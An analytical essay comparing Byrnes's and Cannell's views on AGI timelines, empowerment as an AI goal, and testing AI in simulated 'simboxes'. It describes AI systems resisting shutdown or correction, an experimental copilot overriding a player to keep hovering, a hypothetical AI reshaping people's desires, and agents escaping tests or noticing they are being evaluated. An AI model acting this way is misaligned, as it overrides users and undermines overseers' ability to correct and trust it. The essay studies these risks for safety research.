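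Byrnes guessed that developing the algorithms would take 5 to 30 years, though he admitted that this was little more than a wild guess. He expected fixing problems and running the training to take another 5 to 10 years, which would put AGI between 2032 and 2062. Cannell was three-quarters sure that it would arrive by 2032, the earliest date in Byrnes's range.

As a counterexample to the view that ideas come easily, Byrnes cited belief propagation, a method for working out many linked probabilities by passing messages between them. Judea Pearl published it in 1982, and Byrnes couldn't see why nobody had done so in 1962, or even 1922. He concluded that AGI might arrive 10 or 20 years after many groups have enough computing power for it. One example can't show how common such delays are, and few people in 1922 would have had a use for an algorithm that is only practical on a computer. The history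 of neural networks also fits Cannell's view fairly well. Researchers had many-layered networks by the late 1960s, but deep learning took off only around 2010, partly because computers had been too slow.

Byrnes suspected that Cannell had small adjustments to deep learning in mind, while Byrnes himself was thinking of something bigger. He wouldn't say what, because he considers the question extremely relevant to building AGI and only slightly relevant to making it safe. That may be responsible, but it means readers can't check this part of his case.

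Scott Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, gauges the size of the missing idea by arranging the landmarks of AI as a family tree and asking where AGI would branch off from today's language models. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. His most recent landmarks are the transformer in 2017, the training methods behind chatbots in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. Cannell's timing is reasonable if AGI is only one more step of that kind away, but Byrnes's estimate of decades looks more likely if AGI branches off much earlier.

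### Where things stand in late 2026

Cannell didn't expect the transformers of 2022 to become AGI unchanged, because he thought the right algorithms were still missing. Developers have since added to the transformer without abandoning it, and their systems have improved quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures how long skilled humans take on tasks that a system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this figure now doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

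Byrnes has not changed his mind about large language models (LLMs). In 2025 he wrote in *Foom & Doom 1* that most people in AI safety expect them to scale to superintelligence, "and I don't". On 4 December 2026, in *My AGI safety research*, he again described the brain's learning algorithm as "different from and more powerful than LLMs". He carried that passage over from the previous year with minor updates, so it isn't a considered response to the latest results.

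Byrnes gives his reasons in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, from January 2026. He thinks people who are impressed by language models' answers to exam questions confuse intelligence with book smarts. His test is whether an AI can found a company and build it up over several years to $1 billion in annual revenue, with no human help, and he says language models fall "wildly, comically short" of this. He also argues that they can't really work things out beyond what humans already know, the way human societies can. METR's task-length figures don't test either claim directly, because they come from tasks that have checkable answers and take people hours or days, not years.

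METR also tested models on tasks that call for more judgement, and they performed worse. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Byrnes wrote in January 2026 that he expected superintelligent brain-like AGI in 5 to 25 years (2031 to 2051), or perhaps sooner or later. The far end is 11 years earlier than in his 2022 forecast, although he is now forecasting superintelligence and not just AGI. Cannell wrote in 2023 that he expected mostly smooth but "crazy transformative" progress towards a singularity around 2048, with large numbers of AGIs well before then. This is compatible with the 75% chance he gave to AGI by 2032.

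Other forecasters now expect AGI earlier than Cannell's date and Byrnes's entire range. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every author thinks AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

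Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI doing AI research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The estimate is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

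These findings pose a problem for Cannell's argument about takeoff, because they concern AI doing research, which energy limits on chips do little to restrain. So far, though, a doubling of the pace looks more like the smooth progress he predicted than an overnight explosion. Byrnes expects a much more abrupt change, but only after a new kind of AI arrives. He has guessed that getting from the first useful version of it to full superintelligence would take just dozens or hundreds of person-years of research. Evidence from language models can't test that guess directly.

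Whether Cannell's forecast has already come true depends on what counts as AGI. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Benchmark scores can also depend on the software used to run the model. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts agents into unfamiliar environments without instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

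Cannell's forecast came true about six years early by Huang's loose standard, but AGI hasn't arrived by Byrnes's company test, and Cannell still has until 2032. Byrnes says he neither knows nor cares exactly where the line is, and he doesn't need to, since he is forecasting a particular kind of algorithm. But without a clear line, it is hard to check his other prediction from 2022, that researchers on paths unlike the brain would fail or drift towards it. If developers reach AGI by giving language models the ability to keep learning on the job, Byrnes could count that as drift, while Cannell could count it as one of the ideas he considers easy to come by.

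Cannell's view that ideas follow hardware has held up better so far than Byrnes's expectation of a long wait, because AI has advanced a long way in four years with a few additions to the transformer and much more computing power. Byrnes may still be right that something important is missing, but even then the wait could be shorter than he thought in 2022, since language models can help researchers look for it.

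## Whether an AI that empowers people would be safe, and whether simulated worlds could test it

Cannell thinks AGI should aim to empower humans, which would serve their long-term values without the AI having to learn them. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, he argues that this is also safer. People's values change, and he expects them to change faster once people can redesign their own minds, so an AI that locked in a mistaken model of those values could do lasting damage.

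Cannell also thinks such an AI would be about as easy to build as a selfish one, since the two differ mainly in whose options they try to increase. He concludes that anything that would stop a human-empowering AI from working would probably stop a selfish one too. That is plausible for computational problems, but Byrnes's main objection is about what happens if the AI works. A selfish AI that accumulated options forever without using them would still succeed by its own standard, but people whose AI did this on their behalf might never get anything they wanted.

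### Options that nobody may spend

In *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes separates what people ultimately want, such as love, beauty, fun and kittens, from the power that helps them get it. People gather power to spend it, but an AI that cared only about their power would want them never to spend it, and would prefer that they didn't even want to. The problem remains if the AI wants people to have power eventually. Anyone with real power today can give it up tomorrow, by emptying a bank account or jumping off a cliff, so an AI that always looks to tomorrow has a reason to keep withholding power, and people never get it.

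Cannell imagines two stages. In the first, the AI gathers power and hands it to people, who by then may have uploaded their minds to computers. In the second, people use up that power as they like. Byrnes likes this story but doubts that the AI would let the second stage happen. It would foresee people using up their power and could prevent it, for instance by deleting their desire to do so while uploading them. Cannell answers by giving the AI's goal a deadline. Suppose mass uploading becomes feasible in 2048, and the AI's goal is to maximise human empowerment in 2048. The goal then doesn't cover what people do with their power in 2049. Byrnes agrees that an AI with this goal wouldn't have the problem if the goal stayed stable.

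A deadline wouldn't stop an AI from changing what people want in the years before it, though. Byrnes had earlier described an AI that makes someone hungrier for power on Monday so that she gathers more of it from Tuesday onwards. An AI with a 2048 deadline could do the same in 2040. Cannell replied that an AI cleverer than people would do better to earn the wealth itself than to brainwash anyone into earning it. That removes one motive for changing her, but the AI would still gain by making her reluctant to spend what it earns.

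Cannell accepts that an AI pursuing only people's long-term empowerment would never favour using the power gained to satisfy their wants, which is why his title says "(almost)". He proposes that the AI learn people's short-term wants directly, which he thinks is much easier than modelling their long-term ones, and use empowerment for the rest.

Suppose someone has eight coins and can use each in one of two ways. While she holds them, she has 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, or 8 bits of options. A feast costs three coins and leaves her 5 bits. An AI that counts only options forbids the feast, however much she would enjoy it. Now suppose the AI also adds a learned value for the feast, with each bit of options worth 1. If the feast is worth 4, having it scores 4 + 5 = 9 against 8 for saving, and the AI allows it. If the feast is worth 2, having it scores 7 and the AI forbids it. The decision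 therefore depends on the learned value, but also on how much each bit is worth. At 1.5 per bit, saving scores 12 and a feast worth 4 scores 11.5, so the AI forbids it.

A feast is at least a short-term want, but raising a child takes decades and uses up options throughout, so a model of short-term wants might not cover it. One commenter mentioned environmentalists who let others tie them to a tree, giving up their freedom of movement for something they care about more. Byrnes suspects that if the learned part were good enough, the empowerment part would be unnecessary or even harmful. An AI that wanted people to flourish would already give them power wherever that helped.

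### Changing people to fit the goal

Byrnes also worries about Goodhart's law, which says that a stand-in for a goal tends to stop tracking the goal when someone optimises it hard. Friendship and fun usually make people more capable, so an AI that pursued human power would support them at first. But Byrnes expects a very capable AI to find cases where giving them up would empower people more. For example, a futuristic system of smart contracts (agreements that software enforces automatically) might coordinate people better than trust and friendship do. The AI could then install the contracts and remove the feelings. Byrnes says he would hate this outcome even if it left people more empowered.

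Cannell answers that empowerment is an unusually safe stand-in, because the best long-term plans for almost all goals involve increasing it. For the rest, he relies on the model of short-term wants, on controlling how heavily the AI weighs the distant future, and on a conservative definition of "humanity" that stops the AI from changing people too much. He points out that any scheme needs such a definition, because without one an AI could satisfy its goal by absorbing people into itself.

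Much depends on how empowerment is defined, because nearly everything an AI does will change somebody's brain a little. A commenter under Byrnes's post observed that deciding which changes empower a person and which disempower her may be as hard as specifying human values. Losing interest in video games is probably a smaller change than losing interest in one's children, but an AI can't tell that by counting the person's options.

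Cannell isn't sure that his own scheme would preserve all human values. He wrote that optimising only for empowerment "may eventually change us or strip away some of our human values", though clearly not most of them. He added that uploaded minds competing for resources would face the same pressure anyway. But even if competition might erode values such as friendship, that is hardly a reason to build an AI that speeds up the process.

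An AI might also learn the wrong concept of empowerment. Byrnes asked himself how to spend $1 trillion to empower a pet turtle as much as possible and had no idea. He expects an AI to learn the concept from everyday examples of people helping people, which would give it no clear way to extend the concept to strange futures. He would prefer that researchers work out the formula now and teach it to the AI with many worked examples.

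The standard formula can also assign high empowerment to someone who has no useful control. Another commenter imagined an AI that puts a person in front of a box which scrambles her every action and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Each action leads to a different universe, so the formula gives her enormous empowerment, even though she has no idea which action leads where. Cannell's suggestion of counting only the actions that a limited mind could find would deal with this case, because she couldn't find the action that leads to the universe she wants. The commenter also noted that people often choose to limit their own power, for instance so that nobody can destroy the sun with a typo. A better way of measuring empowerment wouldn't solve that problem.

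### Whether there is a convergence theorem

In his replies to Byrnes, Cannell appeals to "convergence theorems" which he says show that optimising for someone's power now amounts to optimising for whatever they will value later. A commenter asked where the proof was, and whether Cannell meant the work of the AI researcher Alexander Turner or something else. The question got no reply. Under his own post, Cannell had already written the claim out as a limit:

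as β → 1, f( Σ βᵗ P(wₜ) ) ≈ f( Σ βᵗ V(wₜ) )

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V measures what a person values, and P measures her power. The planner f picks the course of events with the highest total. The discount factor β sets how much later moments count. As β approaches 1, the distant future counts nearly as much as the present. Cannell stated the claim without proof and later agreed that it fails for some values, such as those of a person who wants to die.

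It also seems to fail for quite ordinary values. Suppose a fortune doubles every year that nobody touches it, and its owner has 30 years to live and values only what she spends. Her best plan is to save for 29 years and spend everything in the last. An AI that maximises the fortune would also save for 29 years, but it would keep saving in the last year too. She would get nothing, even though the two plans match for all but one year, as Cannell says they should.

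Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a related result for a simplified world with a finite number of states and an agent that always acts in the best way for its reward function. For example, an agent might face a fork where going left leads to one place to settle and going right leads to a choice of two. Three different rewards can be assigned to the three places in six ways, and if the agent cares about the long run, going right is best in four of them. More generally, if the options down one path include a copy of the options down the other plus some extras, that path is best for most reward functions.

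So an agent with a goal will usually keep its options open. Cannell needs something closer to the converse, that an AI will achieve someone's goals by keeping her options open. The theorems don't show this, and Turner and colleagues even describe an environment where seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. Their results are also about "most" reward functions, counted by shuffling rewards among states, whereas people's values are one particular set. And they measure power as the average, over many reward functions, of how well an agent could do from a given state, partly because information-theoretic empowerment, which Cannell's formula uses, gives counterintuitive results in some situations.

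*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem beyond perfectly optimal agents to many other ways of making decisions, including any that depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. This makes it more relevant to real AI, but it is still about agents gaining power for their own ends.

The theorems also matter if developers get the goal slightly wrong. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents which maximise average reward would generally prevent people from switching them off, if they could. An AI with a faulty definition of human empowerment would have the same reason to resist correction. Cannell thinks an AI's willingness to accept correction matters only if it doesn't start out with the right goal. But many details of the goal are still open, which is a strong reason to want an AI that accepts correction.

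### Experiments with AI helpers

A few researchers have built helpers that work this way in small games. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the choices open to another agent, the leader, without telling the helpers what the leader wanted. They measured choice either by the variety of states the leader could reach within a given number of steps or, with less computation, by how evenly the leader's policy spread its next move over the available actions. In a deterministic world, the first measure equals empowerment if empowerment is calculated using the leader's actual behaviour instead of the best possible spread of actions.

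In one grid world, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Franzmeyer and colleagues tested helpers that looked 1, 3 and 12 steps ahead, with a low and a high weight on the future. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave the future enough weight opened the door. In a second grid world, the door was always open and the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way, but some short-sighted ones blocked the entrance because the leader would have few options in a dead end.

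This is a small example of Byrnes's objection, since the leader wanted something in a place with few options and the helper kept the leader out. Looking further ahead probably solved the problem because a leader that walks into a dead end can walk out again, whereas spent money doesn't come back. The team also tested an earlier method, *Assistance via Empowerment*, which Du and colleagues published in 2020. It opened the door only when it looked 3 steps ahead, and at that setting it blocked the corridor, so no setting passed both tests.

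The helpers also did well in harder games. In a foraging game, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. With a cooperative partner, the leader scored 94.3% of the maximum and its measured choice was 55.3% of the maximum. With a partner that moved at random, the figures were 4.0% and 19.1%, so choice was a good guide to success. Helpers that Franzmeyer and colleagues trained only to increase the leader's choice were about as useful as helpers trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, where three helpers protected a leader from pursuers, the choice-trained helpers did better than those trained on the leader's reward. The team attributes this to feedback, which the choice-trained helpers got at every step and the others got only when a pursuer caught the leader.

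These results support the modest claim that an AI can help someone without knowing her goals. But the leaders' behaviour was fixed before the helpers began to learn, so no helper could have changed what its leader wanted. In the tag game, keeping the leader free also meant making the pursuers fail. An AI that served all of humanity would constantly face such conflicts. Cannell suggested either treating humanity as one coordinated agent or working out how groups should make decisions, but wrote that he wasn't sure yet.

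A commenter pointed Cannell to a more worrying result in the paper by Du and colleagues. They trained a copilot to help a player land a spacecraft in a video game, rewarding it partly for the landing and partly for the player's empowerment. When they weighted empowerment too heavily, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air has more options than one on the ground. Cannell replied that the game is too short. If fuel could run out and the crew had years of work to do after touching down, landing would empower them more than hovering. He is probably right, but the copilot would then allow the landing because of those later years, and it might still refuse someone who simply wanted to land.

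More recent work makes it easier for an AI to learn this approach from experience. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) describes an AI that records what happens as it works alongside a person, then learns to predict later states of the world both with and without knowing what the person just did. It earns more reward when knowing her action improves the prediction, because that means her action made a difference. In some of the experiments the person keeps learning too, which is closer to real life than experiments with a leader whose behaviour is fixed. But the reward still measures how much her actions affect what happens later, whether or not they get her what she wants.

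### How a simbox would work

Cannell wants to test the design of an empowering AI in simulated worlds before releasing it, because he doesn't think arguments or small games are enough. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* calls these worlds simboxes. The first could be text adventures run by a language model, later ones might resemble Minecraft, and the most advanced would be detailed fantasy worlds. In these, magic would replace technology, so agents could discover dangerous powers without hearing of computers or even having words for computation and simulation. Cannell argues that an agent can use only the knowledge its world contains, just as a genius born in a village in 400 BCE might at best have become Plato, and more likely a farmer, so the risk of escape would be tiny.

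Panels of human judges would score how well each agent treats the others. The scores would never reach the agents, so they couldn't learn to please the judges. An agent that expects a god to reward good behaviour has a selfish reason to behave well, so Cannell wants worlds where the agents' beliefs don't include divine judgement of kindness.

In the most demanding test, one agent gains supreme magical power. It can either give up its own life to bring all the other agents back to life and empower them permanently, or keep permanent power at their expense. Cannell also suggests copying the other agents out of the simulation at the end and asking which winner's world they would like to live in. Once a design had passed, the developers would train a new agent with the same design in the real world.

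Judges could also read the agents' inner monologues. Byrnes thinks this is worth trying but expects gaps, since his own monologue is full of made-up terms that only he understands.

In *Blog post review*, an outside reviewer who likes the simbox idea doubts that developers could afford enough computing power for simulations on this scale. A simulated village might be enough to reveal a psychopathic agent, but developers would need a larger society to see how an agent treats outsiders. A world with few resources might also make an agent less ambitious than it would be in ours. Cannell would save computer memory by letting agents share most of their skills and memories, but this would make it harder to test many different sets of instincts.

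### Whether good behaviour would carry over

Byrnes says developers could start with a strong theory of why their AI will be safe and use a simbox to check it, or they could tinker with the AI until it passes the simbox tests. He sees these as the ends of a range and hopes for something in between, as close to the theory-first end as possible. Cannell says developers may prefer to start with a theory but will mostly settle for tinkering, because tinkering drove most of the progress in deep learning. Byrnes thinks Cannell is underselling himself, since Cannell's plan already includes specific ideas about how alignment would work and how it could fail.

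The problem with tinkering is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people test a system and those in which it is later used. Keeping agents ignorant of computers makes escape less likely, but it also makes the simbox less like the real world. Training that produces a kind agent in the simbox could produce a dangerous one outside it. With a theory, developers would at least know which differences matter. But Byrnes thinks developers can't yet test safely for what happens when an agent first learns about computation, because no one understands it well enough.

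Cannell replied that people born in 2000 AD are about as aligned with one another as people born in 0 AD were, despite everything that changed in between, and that any useful method for aligning an AI should be at least as robust. In the comments, Byrnes offered a thought experiment that partly supports Cannell. God gives you a human brain with some of its innate drives missing, and you have to fill the gaps so that the person grows up altruistic. You may test as many versions as you like in societies of 0 AD until you find one that reliably turns out altruistic in all of them. Byrnes thinks it's a good guess that this version would also turn out altruistic in 2022, on the first try, though this doesn't remove all his worries.

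The comparison works best for an AI that enters the world as one more person of ordinary abilities. Someone born in 2000 can't copy herself or rewrite her own mind, but an AGI might do both. Cannell's final test covers sudden power, but an agent that has just become supreme in a simulated world of magic still doesn't know that it is software, or that its makers can read its thoughts and switch it off.

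Cannell's plan also depends on agents that know nothing of our world, and he warned against giving an untested AI the internet's knowledge. Today's leading models instead learn from vast amounts of human text, including plenty about computers, simulations and AI safety tests, and some can detect when they are being tested. To follow Cannell's plan, a developer would have to start again with an agent that learns only from its simulated world, and the reviewer has little confidence that this could compete with other ways of training AI.
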